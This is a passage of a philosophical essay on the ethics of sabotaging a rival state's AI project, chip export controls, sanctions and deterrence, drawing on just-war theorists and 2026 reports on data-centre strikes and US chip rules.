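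Rodin contrasts this with a man who pulls the lever of a machine that will kill his victim in a year. If the victim will have no later chance to stop the machine, he may defend himself at once, because the man has already taken a wrongful step, even though the harm is a year away. On this view, B may not attack A just because A is acquiring a new capability or because the balance of power is shifting towards A.

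B might answer that A has taken such a step by declaring hostile aims and gathering the means to carry them out. Rodin thinks this reasoning would make B a legitimate target too, because a state with a published doctrine of preventive attack has also declared that it will use force and has prepared its armed forces to do so. Rodin calls this the conspiracy paradox. Under MAIM, A could use the same reasoning to justify wrecking B's cyber command before B attacked A's training run.

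A defender of MAIM can say that B's threat is conditional, like a householder's warning to burglars that he keeps a dog. The householder has not conspired against anyone, since burglars can avoid the dog by staying out. That seems right, but the householder is entitled to this defense because burglary is wrong. B needs an independent reason for thinking that recursion is wrong, and its own threat to stop recursion does not provide one.

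In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Vergara argues that how soon an attack will come should not affect whether force is justified. He compares a 5 percent chance of invasion in three days with a 95 percent chance of invasion in ten years. In both cases, the defender can succeed only by striking now. The usual distinction between preemption and prevention favours force in the first case and forbids it in the second, and Vergara thinks it gets both wrong. People mistake nearness for what matters because near attacks are usually more certain than distant ones. He concludes that states may use force against nearly certain violations of their rights but not against uncertain ones, such as a 10 percent chance of invasion.

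His proposal explains why a deadline alone does not justify B, but it needs some limit on how states add up risks over time. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any one year, the chance that it attacks within *n* years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 80 percent after just over fifteen years. Luban uses this example and does not accept that such an attack is imminent. The total is high only because fifteen years give the rival plenty of time to change its mind, or something time to go wrong, and the rival may have no wish to attack at all.

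### A rival six months from recursion

Suppose B's intelligence service reports that A will be ready to start an intelligence recursion at one large data centre in about six months. The service has intercepted engineers' messages and seen orders for chips, and it puts the chance that A will start at 70 percent. B's scientists give the recursion an even chance of producing superintelligence, and a one in five chance that a superintelligence built by A would lead to an attack on B or disaster for everyone. These figures are invented, but any honest estimate would have to combine several steps like these. Multiplied together, they give a 7 percent chance of attack or disaster, which is frightening but far below Vergara's 95 percent.

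To show just cause, B needs evidence that A threatens a grave wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the target of sabotage as an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but a state cannot establish aggression just by calling a project aggressive. Intercepted messages about chips show only how far along the project is. A written order for A's general staff to plan a disarming attack on B with the new system would be much stronger evidence.

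Israel had something closer to this when it bombed the Osirak reactor. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case for that raid. Iraq had so much oil that it hardly needed a reactor for electricity, it had refused to sign an armistice with Israel in 1949, and an official Baghdad newspaper had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Even so, he warns that states are hard to predict, because many people with conflicting aims share the power to decide. As a test, he suggests counting how many of the forecasts about governments in last month's newspapers came true.

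### When the danger is an accident

B may fear that A's system will escape control and kill everyone, including A's leaders, even if A means no harm. In that case even the best spies would find no secret war plan, because none exists, and Walzer's first condition, a manifest intent to injure, is not met.

Luban's exception does not apply here either. According to the English abstract of his article, the gravity of the threat "must arise from the intentions of the target state". In the article, he objects that a rule based only on how deadly and probable a danger is, and on whether the state responsible will remove it, would make a target of any country that lets its factories release deadly waste across a border or chooses to emit large amounts of greenhouse gas. A government that loses control of its AI is much more like those polluters than like Hitler.

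Luban excludes unintended dangers to keep the number of permissible wars small, not because he thinks accidental deaths matter less. He remarks that death is death for the people facing it, whether it comes from terrorists or from a factory. Someone could therefore accept his reasoning and still propose a further exception for accidents that would kill everybody. They would have to show that such dangers are rare and that governments can tell them apart from ordinary ones.

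Rodin's machine example gives B's case some support. If A's leaders start a process that they know they may be unable to stop, they have pulled the lever, even though they hope the machine will cure malaria. Vergara's remark that drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt also supports the earlier reply to Lee, that a project can wrong people just by endangering them. B could then be certain of the wrong without being certain of any deaths. But neither argument applies until A starts the recursion or is just about to. Six months earlier, A is still building the machine and may yet decide not to pull the lever.

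McMahan also describes a justification for force that does not depend on guilt. He imagines doctors finding that a five-year-old boy has a rare set of genes that gives carriers a better than 99 percent chance of becoming serial killers. The boy torments animals but has committed no crime. Perhaps the public may lock him away for life if nothing milder will protect it. McMahan thinks this would still wrong the boy, as quarantine can wrong someone who is merely infectious. The public would need an overwhelming reason, and would owe him as good a life as it could provide.

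A's leaders are less innocent than the boy, because they chose to run the project. McMahan has argued elsewhere that even a motorist whose car goes out of control through no fault of his own is liable to defensive force, because he chose to drive and knew that cars can kill. By that reasoning, A's leaders would be liable to such force over an accident they never wanted, at least once it was under way. Their liability would be greater if they had carried on despite warnings from their own scientists. If they had good reason to think the system safe, B would have to rely mostly on necessity, as in the boy's case. B would then need stronger evidence and the mildest method that could work, and it should expect to compensate the people it harmed.

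### The remaining criteria

Apart from legitimate authority, which an agreed ban is meant to supply, B still has to satisfy four criteria.

*Right intention* requires that B act to end the danger and not to take the lead. Outsiders can judge this by what B does with its own AI research, whether it copies A's models before destroying them, and whether it would call off the attack if A agreed to inspections. Dipert leaves this criterion out of his list. It seems hard to omit here, because other countries will have to take much of B's evidence on trust, and B has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it stands to gain from the strike.

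One of Lee's objections to Buchanan and Keohane concerned *last resort*. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, he lists options a state still has while an attack lies in the future, such as negotiation, new alliances or stronger deterrence. Rodin makes a similar complaint about the 2026 war on Iran. He told Gildea that stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon was a legitimate aim, but that the United States had earlier walked away from a deal that limited enrichment and let inspectors in. B should therefore be able to produce a dated record of what it offered A. A proposal for both to halt, with inspectors in both countries, would count as an offer, but a demand that A stop while B carries on hardly would.

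*Prospect of success* requires that an attack be likely to remove the threat, not just to hit the building. B would have to know whether A keeps copies of its models elsewhere and whether a third country is close behind. Dipert recounts that in 1953, when the Soviet Union had just acquired the hydrogen bomb, President Eisenhower rejected attacking it, mainly because no single attack seemed likely to remove the threat for good.

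This criterion works against the previous one. Every month that B spends negotiating gives A time to copy its models and move its chips, so B's generals will say the best moment to strike is before the talks begin. Dipert questions whether a state must wait until the last moment if by then it could no longer defend itself. But if B accepts that argument with six months left, it could also accept it with three years left, when it would know much less about A's plans.

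Rodin distinguishes narrow from wide *proportionality*. Narrow proportionality compares the force used against an attacker with the harm the attacker threatens, so it rules out shooting someone to avoid a slap. Wide proportionality concerns harm to everyone else. Lee doubts that an effective preventive war could be proportionate, because the danger usually lies in what the enemy's leaders intend, and the state that starts the war would have to overthrow them. Proportionality is easier to achieve if A's leaders mean no harm, because the danger then lies in their machines, which B could wreck while leaving the government alone. B would still have to count the victims of any war that followed.

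This criterion can fail to restrain governments when the feared harm is extinction. If eight billion lives are at stake, a one in a million chance of losing them all comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which a government could use to justify extensive bombing. Dipert's rough formula guards against this. He lets the justification for war rise with the product of the harm's probability, its size and the danger of waiting, but he requires each of the three to reach its own minimum. A "somewhat likely" threat is never enough for him, however terrible the outcome. He requires evidence that is all but certain, so B's 7 percent does not meet his standard.

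### Who is liable to attack

Even a justified strike hits particular people, and B has to ask what each of them has done. According to McMahan, people become liable to attack in war by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, or for some other wrong that gives a just cause for war. This is one of the main problems with preventive war, because the attacker has to kill soldiers who may know nothing of their government's plans, some of whom will have left the army before anyone carries the plans out.

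A's leaders are the most responsible, since they ordered the recursion and could cancel it, but they are unlikely to be in the data centre. McMahan thinks attacking a country's political leaders would probably backfire, and would weaken a useful convention against assassination.

The engineers vary in how responsible they are. One who designs the recursion and has read the warnings about it shares the responsibility. Another may have joined the company to make its systems safer, and a technician who replaces cooling fans may have no idea what the chips are computing. McMahan finds it plausible that soldiers who volunteer accept some responsibility in advance for whatever unjust war their government plans, but he would hold conscripts responsible only to a very low degree. He also thinks that the less responsible people are, the less harm an attacker may do to them. An engineer who could easily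 work elsewhere is more like the volunteer. Most of the engineers are also legally civilians, so nobody may aim at them even if the building is a lawful target.

Guards would protect the building whatever it contained. A guard who fights saboteurs reasonably believes he is stopping a crime, which hardly makes him liable to be killed. Customers who rent space on the same servers have even less to do with the danger. One may be a hospital that stores patient records there, and its patients have never heard of the project. The people who live next door have no part in the project either, but they could be harmed if the building caught fire.

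B's bombs would therefore fall mostly on people with little or no liability, while the most liable people would be in an office elsewhere. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that break machines, and to use them when the building is nearly empty. Israel's bombing of Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. McMahan wrongly says that nobody was hurt, and he praises Israel for bombing on a Sunday, when he says the French engineers were away.

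### When a data centre is a lawful target

The separate body of law on what armies may hit once they are fighting gives B no right to start a fight. Existing law also does little to restrain A. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the UN Charter and the laws of war badly neglect what states do with disruptive technology in peacetime.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 gave lawyers an actual case to examine. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls them the first documented time a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centres. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". American and Israeli forces then bombed at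 least two data centres in Tehran.

ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that the law treats a data centre as an object, like a bridge or a factory. An object is a lawful target, or "military objective", if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Use" refers to what the building does now, and "purpose" to what its owners intend for it later. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) adds that the law has no "dual-use" category, so a building is either a military objective or a civilian object.

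Military use can make a largely civilian building a target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer in The Hague, told The Intercept that on the dominant view the entire building can become a target once it makes an effective contribution to military action. The attacker must still limit the harm to civilians. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, who analysed the Gulf strikes for Just Security, argue that the attacker must strike only the part of the building with the military servers if it is able to.

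In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers doubt that a bomb can be so selective, because military and civilian data may be mixed on the same machines. They consider attacks on data centres generally unlawful and the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, since they found no public evidence that the Gulf sites were serving any army. The strikes interrupted banking, and SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, reports that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. If the law requires the most selective method available, B could more easily defend a cyberattack on A's training run than an air raid on the building.

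Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre could qualify as a target while it was training a language model for military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects. Past training would not count. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up their airstrikes on Iran, and Anthropic built the model partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. By Kalpouzos's reasoning, Iran could have had an argument for hitting that site if the data centre was improving Claude for the war at the time.

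If A had a contract to hand its superintelligence to its air force, B could argue that the data centre had a military purpose, though only in a war that was already lawful for B to fight. Suppose instead that A wants the system for medical research and B fears that A will lose control of it. The data centre then contributes nothing to military action, so it remains a civilian object even if the system might kill everyone. A country at war could therefore lawfully bomb a small server room that sorts drone footage but not this far more dangerous data centre. The rule is sensible despite this seemingly absurd result, because it stops armies from choosing civilian targets according to their own theories of what is dangerous.

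Moffet and Travers want states to keep military computing in separate buildings from civilian computing, much as they must keep munitions factories out of residential areas. A could also house its recursion separately, which would make the hospital's records safer but the project easier for B to attack.

### What an exception would need

Hendrycks and Khoja made the best case for an exception, which is that B may get no later chance to resist. McMahan accepts this kind of argument for a patient who will be completely paralysed in a week. The patient's enemy has written detailed plans to kill him then, and the police don't believe the patient. Lee cites a legal test from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein that suits such cases better than imminence does. Dinstein would allow a first strike once an opponent has set out on "an irreversible course of action" that leads to an attack.

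An exception for AI could build on these ideas by setting three conditions. The harm would have to be irreversible. There would have to be no later chance to act, because the system would soon be impossible to stop. And the danger would have to extend to everyone, including A's own citizens, which would distinguish the case from an ordinary struggle for advantage. Human extinction would clearly meet the first and third conditions. Whether a recursion met the second would depend on how fast it ran and whether A could still switch it off.

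Governments can easily claim all this. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the greater the threat, "the greater is the risk of inaction", even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. It invaded Iraq the next year over weapons that did not exist. Lee expects one such war to provide a precedent for others and a pretext for plain aggression. He also doubts that a narrower permission would help much, because rules against war work best when they draw a bright line, and this one would depend on judgements open to controversy and bias.

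Luban reserves preventive force for the intended victim, which keeps the number of possible attackers small. This is one of his main safeguards, and it fails if an AI project threatens the whole world. Every country is then a victim, and nearly two hundred governments could claim the right to bomb the project.

The three conditions would also have justified attacks that hardly anyone would defend. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals endangered almost everyone. A nuclear war would have been irreversible, and nobody could have recalled the missiles after launch. Under the three conditions, Sweden would have been justified in bombing American missile silos in 1965. But the chance of a war in any given month was small, and an attack on the silos might well have started one. So an exception would also need a high probability of disaster and good evidence that force would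 lower it.

B should not be the only judge of that evidence. Dipert argues that if a state cannot convince numerous like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, this is strong evidence that its case is too weak. For AI, the most useful witnesses would be governments that have no project and nothing to gain from A's failure, along with scientists inside A who think their own work is unsafe. If B cannot persuade such governments and scientists in six months, it probably lacks the evidence the exception requires.

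## Whether export controls and sanctions are refusals or coercion

A government that lacks the evidence to justify an air strike can still stop selling chips, and many people would not call that coercion. A farmer may refuse to sell hay to a neighbour who keeps a dangerous bull, and the neighbour cannot call this an attack, because the hay was never his. Likewise, no country is owed another's chips, and if the United States keeps Nvidia's best processors at home, China has roughly what it would have had if Nvidia had never designed them.

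A state that refuses to sell usually goes on building AI itself, so it is not quite abstaining. But its refusal can be defended in the same way as abstaining, because it withholds only its own help. In terms of the distinction between doing and allowing, that counts as allowing. This argument gets weaker as the state also tries to control the help that others provide.

### When withholding something is a threat

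A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless he complies, and an offer is one to make him better off if he does. Both definitions compare the outcome with a *baseline* situation, and philosophers disagree about how to choose it.

In a 1969 essay, Nozick took the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events. He imagined a drug dealer who regularly supplies an addict and one day says he will sell only if the addict beats somebody up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but the addict was counting on them, so Nozick considered this a threat. By that standard China has a complaint, because its companies had bought advanced American chips for years before the controls began.

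"Expected" can also mean what a person is owed. In another of Nozick's cases, a man who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. Compared with the usual morning, this is an offer. Compared with what the slave is entitled to, which is not to be beaten, it is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. That seems right for the slave, but it seems too generous to a customer who is used to a bargain, because a seller who proposed to end the bargain unless the customer did something in return would be making a threat, even if the customer was never owed the bargain.

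The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a 1987 book on coercion, distinguished three possible baselines: what usually happens, what the person expects, and what he is morally entitled to. He relied mostly on the last, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depended on what was at issue. Past trade matters a great deal to whether China will feel threatened, but much less to whether the United States has wronged it.

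Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline at all. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to ask how things would go without the person making the proposal. China would have no American chips without the United States, so on this view a simple refusal to supply them is not a threat.

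Another difficulty is that coercion, on Nozick's account, requires a proposal that the victim gives in to, as E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains. Washington has not proposed to sell China its best chips if China stops training advanced models, so China has nothing to give in to. Strictly speaking, the American controls obstruct China without threatening it. A clear demand would make them more coercive in Nozick's sense but arguably fairer, because China could then end them by complying. The chip embargo in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this advantage, since a state can escape it by joining the treaty.

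### The American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, senior officials worried more about AGI, and slowing China's progress became an aim in itself. Nvidia designed new chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the bureau tightened the limits to cover them.

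In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. Industry and several allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a powerful but older model, to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against such sales, estimating that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

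The policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order now requires, but it means ordinary AI chips and models.) A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use these chips if it provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

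The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they do. An American firm can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian firm can.

The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the controls as closing a gap in existing restrictions, but the rule's stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. So the controls are at least an attempt to slow someone else's AI development, whether or not the method counts as coercive.

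### From refusing to punishing

If the US government only stopped American companies from selling, it would coerce only those companies. One of them, Nvidia, has called the controls "misguided". Governments commonly forbid their own firms to sell missiles or nuclear equipment, and few people think the customers have been coerced. Chinese companies that planned around American chips may reasonably resent a sudden cut-off. That is a reason to give them notice and honour existing contracts, but it does not entitle them to be supplied forever.

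The farmer goes further if he has sold balers to half the district and now forbids the buyers to sell the neighbour hay baled with them. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, depends on American machines and software, so it needs American permission to make the most powerful AI chips for a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster notes that this control still applies worldwide under the November rule.

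Whether restricting whom a buyer may supply is still a refusal depends on the terms of the original sale. If a farmer sells a man a baler on condition that he not supply hay to a neighbour, the buyer has little to complain about. If the farmer adds the condition after the man has paid, he is interfering with what the man does with his own hay. American export licences have long carried conditions on resale, but the US government has also widened the conditions for companies that built their factories under the old ones.

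In October 2025 China announced a similar control, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The US trade representative called this a power grab. China later suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. If it was coercive for China to control what a German company did with magnets it had already bought, it is hard to see why the same kind of control is only a refusal when the United States applies it to chips.

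The United States has also asked its allies to refuse to sell to China. The Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that chip factories need, agreed in 2023 to restrict their own exports. If American officials persuaded them with evidence, China faces three refusals and no coercion. If they agreed because they feared losing American technology or protection, their refusal was not fully voluntary. Outsiders can seldom tell why they agreed, and both reasons may have played a part.

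Punishing third parties for trading is more clearly coercion than refusing to trade. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or export bans on the people involved. This is a threat to make Malaysia worse off than it would normally be unless it polices its data centres for the benefit of the United States.

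A defender of the controls could reply that this is one more refusal, since nobody is owed milk sales either, but threatening to do something permissible can still be coercive. A man may tell his friend's wife about an affair or keep quiet, but he may not demand money for his silence. Nozick's drug dealer also threatens only something permissible, which is to stop selling. A country that depends heavily on American trade has about as much choice as the addict. Members of the World Trade Organization have also promised one another fairly equal treatment, so import restrictions would withhold something that Malaysia has been promised, unless an exception for national security applies.

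The three baselines give different verdicts on whether each measure leaves the person on the receiving end worse off:

| Measure | Compared with past trade | Compared with what people are owed | Compared with a world in which the United States took no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping its own firms | Worse off | No worse off | No worse off |
| Restricting foreign goods made with its technology | Worse off | Depends on the terms of sale | No worse off, if nobody could make the goods without that technology |
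| Pressing allies to refuse | Worse off | Worse off only if the pressure includes threats | Worse off, if the allies would have sold |
| Punishing third parties who trade | Worse off | Usually worse off | Worse off |

The best way to decide whether anyone has been wronged is to compare how they were treated with what they were owed. By that standard, coercion clearly begins when the United States penalises willing sellers. It begins earlier if the US government used threats to win over its allies or changed the terms on foreign manufacturers after the sale. The people coerced are mainly in countries like Malaysia and the Netherlands. China is harmed differently, because it loses suppliers who have been threatened, like a patient whose only local chemist has been frightened out of serving him.

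People who reject this conclusion may be judging coercion by what the coercer does and what power he has. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson observes that most work since Nozick has instead explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Someone who focuses on the coercer may see coercion even in a ban that covers only American firms, because a government with unusual power over a whole industry is using that power to hold another country back.

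In *Coercive Wage Offers*, the philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a man who kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and offers him a miserable job there the next morning. The worker is better off accepting, but the offer is coercive because the kidnapper is keeping him from better jobs on the mainland. Another employer on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, could make the same offer without coercing him. If the United States did nothing more than offer China older chips such as the H200, the offer would be poor but not coercive. It comes closer to the kidnapper's offer when the United States also keeps Taiwanese factories from making better chips for China.

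The controls may still be justified if the AI development they target is dangerous. But a government that threatens others to stop that development has to show that it is dangerous, which the government would not have to do if it only withheld its own technology.

### How much the controls slow China

The effects matter to the justification, since a measure that coerces Malaysia and achieves nothing is hard to defend. The clearest evidence concerns hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, estimated how much power the servers could draw, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside.

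They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. At the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Nvidia's newer B300 has two and a half times the power of an H100, so about 32,000 B300s could match Horinger's current capacity.

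One site cannot represent a country, and Cottier and Bye name two others in China that may match or slightly exceed it. But the national figures support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. According to a longer report from Epoch AI, Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much available in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine.

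Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lag to the export controls, which is plausible because they deny China the best chipmaking equipment. But nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Chan's point about a lack of capital still applies.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power. One explanation is *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial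 use. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

An American official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and gave as much credit to advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

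If the American official is right, Chinese developers learn from each new American model by distilling it, so the United States could slow Chinese AI without coercing anyone by halting its own development. That might slow China more than another round of licences would. If the official is wrong, Chinese researchers are finding their own ways to do more with fewer chips, and the controls will matter less each year. Either way, it is hard to argue that chip controls can hold China back for long while American companies carry on at full speed.

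### The people under broad sanctions

Economic sanctions on a whole country raise a much more serious problem than chip controls. The philosopher Joy Gordon made this objection in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), written while Iraq was under a near-total trade embargo. She compares sanctions to a siege, in which the soldiers and rulers inside the city take what food there is, and the children, the sick and the old go hungry first. Just-war theory forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and Gordon thinks broad sanctions are open to the same charge because they are often meant to make civilians suffer enough to press their government to change course.

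James Pattison, a British political theorist, defends some sanctions in *The Alternatives to War* (2018). He accepts that sanctions can harm innocent people but asks what else a government could do about serious aggression or mass killing. War also kills innocent people, usually more of them, and doing nothing abandons the victims. Sanctions can therefore be the least bad choice even when they would look terrible considered alone.

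This is a good defence when the alternative is war or a massacre. It would be a poor defence of sanctions on a country whose AI project might harm nobody if left alone. A government also has an incentive to exaggerate how close it was to war, because sanctions look mild next to a bombing campaign.

In 2025 Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot published an estimate of the deaths associated with sanctions in *The Lancet Global Health*. They compared death rates by age group in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, with and without sanctions. Countries under sanctions are often already in trouble, so the economists used several statistical methods to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the crisis. They associated unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the United Nations, with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000).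 That is close to some estimates of the yearly death toll of armed conflict. Young children accounted for about half of the deaths over the period.

The economists' statistical methods cannot fully separate deaths caused by sanctions from deaths with other causes, because a government that provokes sanctions may also be wrecking its own economy or fighting a war. Death records are poor in many of the countries concerned, so some of the data are estimates. And the economists found no clear effect from UN sanctions, which is a problem for Gordon, because the UN imposed the embargo on Iraq. The best-known figure for Iraq, half a million dead children, is also unreliable. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the survey behind it. Still, even a tenth of the *Lancet Global Health* estimate would be more than 50,000 deaths a year.

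The study concerns broad economic sanctions, so its figures are not evidence against chip controls, which do not cut off food, medicine or a country's income. Gordon's objection does not easily apply to chip controls either, because they do not use civilian suffering as a means. A chip embargo would work just as well if no ordinary Chinese citizen noticed it.

Civilian losses from chip controls are mostly forgone benefits, and the November rule distributes them oddly. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, because they pose less of a security threat. Without a licence, a Malaysian data centre can rent a thousand advanced chips to a Chinese company that uses them to recommend shoes, but not to one that wants to design malaria drugs. The bureau considers each application separately and might well approve the drug research. But if it means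 to spare civilians, it could exempt medical research too.

### Whether controls make war more or less likely

Embargoes can be followed by war, though advocates of controls often treat them as the peaceful option. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from America. This gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because they believed they had to give up their conquests or seize other oil fields before their reserves ran out. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The embargo did not justify the attack, and Japan was already fighting a brutal war in China.

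Chips are not yet as vital as oil was, because a country without the best processors can still train weaker or fewer models, whereas a navy without fuel cannot sail. The comparison would be more worrying if Chinese leaders came to believe, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that a lead in AI could decide everything. The controls also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, since destroying TSMC's factories would do less harm to Chinese companies if they already cannot buy its best chips.

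So far China has mostly answered refusals with refusals. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, though it later suspended the ban. In November 2026 the rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the two men did not resolve their disputes over chips. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new curbs to test the improved relations. None of this resembles 1941, but the controls may still make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that an American plan, which opened by announcing a race for "global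 dominance", had made life difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

Controls could also prevent a war by giving a frightened government an alternative to bombing. A president who can slow a rival through export licensing has less reason to consider military action, and the requirement that force be a last resort obliges the president to try the milder measure first. But controls can become a step towards force if a government treats their failure as proof that only force will work.

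A milder measure reduces the temptation to attack only if the government using it can see that it is working. Sanctions and inspections had disarmed Iraq before the 2003 invasion, but the Bush administration did not believe this. The effect of chip controls is fairly easy to see, because a government can count cooling towers in satellite images and tell that China's data centres remain far behind. But the images don't show how good the models inside are, and after a surprise like Kimi K3, an anxious government might decide that its controls had failed.

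## Whether threatening sabotage already imposes risk

A government that no longer trusts chip controls may only threaten sabotage. Suppose B warns A that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion, and A drops its plans. B has broken no computers and started no war, so the nurse in Kenya seems to have no grounds for complaint.

A landowner who wires a shotgun to his gate and puts up a warning sign could argue in the same way that nobody gets hurt as long as nobody opens the gate. Most people would still object to the gun. They may think it wrong to be willing to shoot trespassers, even if none ever come, or they may worry that the postman will not see the sign. During the Cold War, philosophers made both objections to nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatened to destroy the other's cities if attacked.

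### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka discusses what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. The principle seems obvious. A man who plans a murder is about as bad as a murderer, even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. The principle also seems to apply to conditional plans. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly a better person because the neighbour happens to stay polite.

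Kavka thinks the principle fails in a rare kind of case, which he calls a special deterrent situation. A country is in one if it correctly believes four things:

1. It probably has to intend to harm innocent people, if provoked, in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack. (A bluff would probably leak.)
2. The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. Both harms are very large, and the harm it threatens is no worse than the one it hopes to prevent, or about as bad.
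4. If the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Nuclear deterrence may be an example. Retaliation would kill millions of civilians after it was too late to save anyone, but the intention to retaliate might save millions by preventing the attack. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, there is never an occasion to act on it.

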